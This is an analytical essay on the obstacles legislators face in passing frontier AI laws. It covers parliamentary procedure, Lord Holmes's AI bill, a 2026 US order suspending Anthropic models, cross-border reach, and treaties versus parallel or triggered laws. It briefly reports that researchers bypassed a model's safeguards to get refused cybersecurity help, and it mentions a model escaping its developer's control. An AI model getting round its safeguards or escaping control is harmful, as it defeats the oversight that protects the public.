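A legislator with a sound draft law on frontier AI still needs debating time, money and a majority to pass it, and in most parliamentary systems ministers control all three. For most legislatures, an enacted law would also have limited reach, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China.

### Why government support matters

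Private members' bills take priority in the British House of Commons on only 13 Fridays a session, about 65 hours, and a few opponents can stop one. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) explains that speeches have no time limit, so one or two MPs can keep talking until the sitting ends at 2.30pm. Supporters can close the debate only if 100 MPs vote for it, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. A bill that the House never reaches can still pass without debate, but a single objection, often from the government, stops it.

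Ministers also control public money. A private member's bill cannot have new spending as its main purpose. If it involves any spending, a committee can't examine its clauses until the Commons has passed a money resolution, which only the government can propose. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes this as a possible government veto. In New Zealand, the government can veto an expensive bill even after the House has passed it, according to RNZ's *Categories and strategy* (2025). A frontier AI law would need money for a regulator, so these rules are a bigger obstacle to it than to a bill that only creates a criminal offence.

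After a legislature passes an act, ministers still set regulators' budgets and usually write the detailed rules. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power and depends on developers' cooperation (Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* reprints the committee's notice). An act could give these bodies new powers, but ministers would have to be willing to staff the bodies and use the powers.

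A determined majority can pass laws that the government opposes. In 2019 MPs twice took control of the Commons timetable and passed acts, sponsored by Yvette Cooper and Hilary Benn, to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without a deal. These acts are an encouraging precedent for a superintelligence bill with a duty to negotiate, because they instructed ministers on an international negotiation. But the governments at the time had no reliable majority, and the acts needed no new regulator.

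American legislators control their own timetable, but they need enough votes to override a president or governor who vetoes their bill.

### How often private members' bills pass

British legislators introduced about 2,500 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them (4.4%) became law. A bill's chances depend heavily on its type. The table adds up the figures for each session in Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*.

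| Type of bill | Who can introduce it | Introduced | Became law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot bill | 20 MPs drawn by lot each session, with priority on Fridays | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation bill | Any MP, without a speech or debate | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Lords bill | Any member of the House of Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten minute rule bill | An MP who wins a slot for a short speech | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |

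Sobel's superintelligence bill belongs to the type with the lowest rate.

The 38% figure for ballot bills is a poor guide to what legislators can do alone, because some of these are "handout" bills, which government departments write and give to MPs who have won a place in the ballot. By January 2026, four private members' bills from the Commons had become law in the session that began in 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026). They dealt with imported pets, protecting livestock from dogs, indemnities for the space industry and absent voting.

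Other parliaments on the British pattern pass non-government bills at similar or lower rates. Muller (2017) calculated that Australia's federal Parliament passed 28 of the 1,370 bills that members and senators introduced without ministerial sponsorship between 1901 and the start of December 2017, or 2%. The lower house debates such a bill only with the government's consent, and 64 bills that had passed the Senate expired there. The parliament that passed the most had a minority Labor government, which had promised two independents time for votes on private members' bills. It passed five, plus one from the Senate's president. In Canada, 69 of the 3,224 such bills introduced or reinstated since January 1994 had received royal assent when J-Source's *The Unknowable Country* counted them, or 2.1%. Opposition MPs had sponsored 21 of the 69.

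India's Parliament has passed 14 private members' bills in its history. Dataful's *Historical Data of Parliament*, which draws on the government's 2026 statistical handbook, lists none after 1970. According to Governance Now's *Democracy denied on Fridays?*, the lower house discussed two of the 729 private members' bills introduced there between 2019 and 2024, and the upper house discussed 14 of 705. Indian governments usually ask the sponsor to withdraw the bill after the debate, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Fridays in Parliament are graveyard of ideas even under Modi govt*. Some ideas become law after the bill fails. In the 1960s Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a future prime minister, failed to pass a bill banning company donations to political parties, and in 1969 the government passed its own restrictions on them.

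These rates understate the prospects of a serious bill, because many legislators introduce bills only to publicise a cause. More than half of the British bills that passed a second reading and secured a committee date between 2010 and 2024 became law. Reaching that stage is the hard part, though even popular bills can fail after it. The bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales had a large public campaign behind it but ran out of time in the 2024–26 session, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*.

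New Zealand gives backbenchers a better chance. Clerks draw members' bills from a biscuit tin, with about 90 bills competing for eight places on the agenda. Marriage equality and assisted dying both became law this way. Camilla Belich, an opposition MP, recently passed a law against wage theft with the votes of one governing party while the other two opposed it. *Politics in a biscuit tin* (Collins, 2026) describes a bill from Laura McClure, of the governing ACT party, to criminalise harmful deepfakes. Te Pāti Māori, which agrees with ACT on very little, supports the bill. An individual legislator probably has the best chance of passing this kind of AI law, because the harm is familiar and existing police and courts would enforce it.

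### Lord Holmes's AI bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, while his party was in government (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023)). He explained its nine clauses to peers at the second reading on 22 March 2024. The full debate is in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates.

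The bill would have created an AI authority to check whether existing regulators and laws could cope with AI and to identify the gaps. Holmes insisted that it would not be a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". Companies would have had to:

- give someone the role of AI officer, responsible for safe and unbiased use;
- label products and services that use AI;
- report their use of other people's data and intellectual property to the authority.

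Other clauses covered trials under regulatory supervision, public consultation, and a power to create offences and fines by regulation. Holmes took many of the bill's principles from the government's own white paper, arguing that principles good enough for a policy document were good enough for a statute. He did not mention training compute or single out the most capable models. He thought the 2023 AI Safety Summit had dealt with safety and that it was time to deal with everything else.

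Several peers praised the bill, and one urged the government to give it parliamentary time. On 24 April the Lords skipped the committee stage, and on 10 May they gave the bill its third reading, less than six months after its introduction. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) still lists the November 2023 text as the current version, so peers did not amend it. Later in May the prime minister called a general election, which ended the session before the Commons debated the bill.

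According to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*, Holmes reintroduced the bill with the same wording on 4 March 2025, under a Labour government. This time it got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). Private members' bills cannot carry over from one session to the next, so it lapsed when the session ended in 2026. It never came to a vote in the Commons under either government. If it had reached the Commons, the new authority would almost certainly have required a money resolution, and so a minister's cooperation.

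Labour's promised bill on the most powerful models has also stalled. Holmes wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that a draft expected by the end of 2024 never appeared, nor did a consultation expected in late 2025. He noted that the government itself had said frontier AI was one of the areas that would need an act of Parliament.

Holmes has since proposed 48 changes to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, wants the bill to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Lord Birt wants it to create a single cyber regulator, a proposal Holmes supports and the government rejects. Sobel, as chair of the human rights committee, has called for a single AI regulator with power to enforce its rules (UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)).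 Holmes's idea has more supporters than it had in 2023, but it still needs a minister to accept it.

### The US executive measures of June 2026

The US government, by contrast, took a frontier model away from its users in one evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes what happened. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and from its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

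The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export.

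Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already perform such tasks, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

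One legal objection is that export law regulates what crosses a border, whereas the models' weights stay in the United States and users abroad reach them through the cloud (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The statutes give officials considerable flexibility, but it is unsettled how they apply to cloud access. The Atlantic Council also objects that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but this order named no prohibited use and suspended the whole model for an entire class of people.

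Officials published no criteria for the order and negotiated the settlement privately, so other companies can't tell what would trigger a similar order or how to avoid one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises a handful of officials for deciding in private on unpublished evidence, and argues that Congress should write the rules. The order also seemed inconsistent with the rest of the government's policy. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, while the Commerce Department had an agreement with the company to test its models.

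An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Speed is the best argument for leaving such powers with the executive, because no legislature could have responded to a newly discovered flaw within a day. But a legislature can decide beforehand who may give such an order, on what evidence and for how long, as the suspension clause of the FRONTIER Act would. Without a statute, the administration has kept its discretion. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration had still not published the framework and that nobody outside it knew which models the framework covered.

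### What a law can reach from abroad

Customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and no foreign parliament could have prevented this. Mondaq's *License To Model* warns companies there that they may lose access to the best American models again. A legislature can forbid or restrict a foreign model at home, but it can't make the developer or the developer's government supply it.

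It can still set conditions in several places.

| Where the law applies | What it can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to people in the country | Test results, incident reports and a local representative, with fines or loss of access | Models that a developer uses only internally, and developers who would rather leave the market |
| Data centres in the country | Registers of large customers, inspections and emergency shutdown | Training and use on computers elsewhere |
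| Purchases by the state | Security clearance and audits before an agency signs a contract | Private customers, and models the state doesn't buy |

Public purchasing is the easiest of these to control, because the state is the customer and can refuse to buy. According to Holmes, the British government's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers set up a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance. Data centres are also easy to regulate, though a developer that dislikes the local rules can usually rent computing power in another country.

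Rules on sales are more ambitious and harder to enforce. The House of Lords voted 203 to 148 for an amendment from Baroness Kidron that would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one that nobody has assessed for that risk. De Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that the minister, Lord Hanson, objected that the offences would apply only to companies based in Britain. Kidron had named ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, all owned by companies headquartered in the United States.

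*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government itself proposed a clause giving ministers powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including to inspect them and test their systems. Such a clause is easy to write, but if a company without British offices refused an inspection, ministers could probably do little except fine it, restrict its service in Britain or ask the US government for help. The threat of losing customers works well for the European Union, with its 27 countries, and moderately well for Britain. A small country that blocked a leading model might harm its own businesses more than the developer.

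A legislature acting alone can do least about risks that arise before a model is sold. A model that escapes its developer's control during training, or is stolen, endangers people in countries where the company never offered it, and those countries' parliaments cannot inspect the laboratory.

### A treaty's advantages over parallel laws

Closing that gap would require the consent of the governments that host the laboratories. The most detailed proposal for obtaining it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until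 it is safe, which could take decades.

The draft treaty would ban new training runs above about 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above about 10^22. People could keep using existing models. The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power that triggers the EU's strictest duties and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A country that copied SB 53 would therefore collect no information about many of the training runs that the treaty would prohibit.

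**Verification.** Under parallel laws, each government inspects companies on its own territory and has to rely on what the others report. Some of the most useful information stays with the regulator. California, for example, keeps companies' summaries of their internal risk assessments confidential. The draft treaty would have intelligence agencies and police locate AI chips by methods such as tracking supply chains and electricity use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those facilities. Governments would also interview researchers to check that nobody was doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

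A legislature can repeal its law whenever it has the votes, without warning other countries. A treaty can require notice and reasons, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Its three-month notice period gives other states time to respond, but North Korea still announced its withdrawal in 2003. A statute can outlast a treaty where the executive controls foreign policy. American presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress, but they cannot repeal an act alone. The strongest arrangement would be a treaty that each country had also written into its own law.

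A country can enforce a parallel law against companies and individuals, but not against other states. If one country stopped enforcing its version, the others would have no agreed remedy. Under the international agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against a state that broke the agreement or a non-member that pursued superintelligence, and could then go further and disrupt the work. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

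The draft has serious problems. Its drafters acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. If developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power, inspectors would have to watch many more chips, and the draft would have to rely more on its restrictions on research. The United States and China would also initially run the executive council, so legislators from other countries would have little influence over rules that bound them.

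### Laws that wait for others

A legislature can pass a law that takes effect only once enough other legislatures have passed the same text. The best-known example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States. Member states promise to give their Electoral College votes, which formally decide the presidency, to the candidate with the most popular votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when states holding a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538, have enacted the compact in substantially the same form.

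Maryland joined first, in 2007. By the end of 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had joined, with 209 electoral votes between them. Governors can still stop a state from joining, as Nevada's did with a veto in 2019, and lawyers disagree about whether Congress would have to approve the compact. A state may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term doesn't take effect until after the next president has qualified for office, so a state can't change the rules once it can guess who will win.

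A frontier AI law can cost a country more than the country gains from it, and a trigger could narrow that gap. Suppose again that the country receives 2% of the worldwide benefit and that the law would cost it 1 unit. If its law alone prevents 5 units of harm worldwide, the country gains 0.1 units, which is less than the cost. If a group of countries with most of the world's developers prevents 100 units, the country gains 2 units and the law is worth having. With a trigger, legislators could vote for the law now, and the country would bear the cost only once the group was large enough.

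In this example, however, a country would do best if the others reached the threshold without it, since it would gain nearly 2 units and give up nothing. Drafters can remove the temptation to stay out by naming countries that must all join, but each of those countries then has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and still hasn't taken effect, 30 years after it opened for signature.

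Somebody would also have to judge whether the laws matched and whether other countries were enforcing them. American states can see one another's certified election results, but no country can easily see what another's laboratories are training. A slow trigger might also be useless, because the compact has not taken effect after almost two decades, much longer than the pause that Scher and colleagues expect a country could achieve by acting alone.

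No AI bill appears to use this device. The British and American bills to ban superintelligence would apply regardless of what other countries did, and the American state laws took effect or will take effect one by one. A trigger would make most sense for a ban or a pause, where acting alone has the greatest drawbacks.

### Whether national laws should come first

In Holmes's debate, a fellow Conservative peer made a good argument for starting with national rules. He said that AI ideally needed a global system of rules, but that the United Nations and the World Trade Organization were under too much strain to supply one soon. He suggested building on the few points countries already agreed on and keeping national rules compatible, so that companies couldn't play one country off against another. He also quoted the government's view that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every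 country once understanding of risk has matured".

National laws would also create much of what a treaty needs. Inspectors can't verify a limit on training unless data centres keep records, and researchers won't report violations without legal protection. Scher and colleagues rely on mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and domestic police to find the chips, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in 1978, nine years before governments agreed on the protocol. By then American producers had reason to want foreign competitors under the same limits. Companies that already have to publish safety frameworks in California might come to want a treaty for the same reason.

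Those who want a treaty first argue that national restrictions would not buy enough time to achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. On these figures, a British or Canadian ban would hardly delay superintelligence at all. Countries that restricted themselves early could also lose bargaining power, because they would have less to offer in exchange for restrictions elsewhere. Legislators might also wrongly conclude that they had dealt with the problem.

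The estimates are rough and predate the models of 2026, but the reasoning is sound for any law that stops companies from doing profitable work. It is much weaker for laws on testing, incident reporting and whistleblowers, which can be worth passing alone.

Legislators who want such laws to lead to a treaty should let their regulators share what they learn with foreign governments. A parliament writing a bill for its own country can easily leave this out. Conner found that even the American framework left it unclear whether companies could share their models with other governments. An agreement on verification would be difficult to start if national rules prevented regulators from sharing information with each other.
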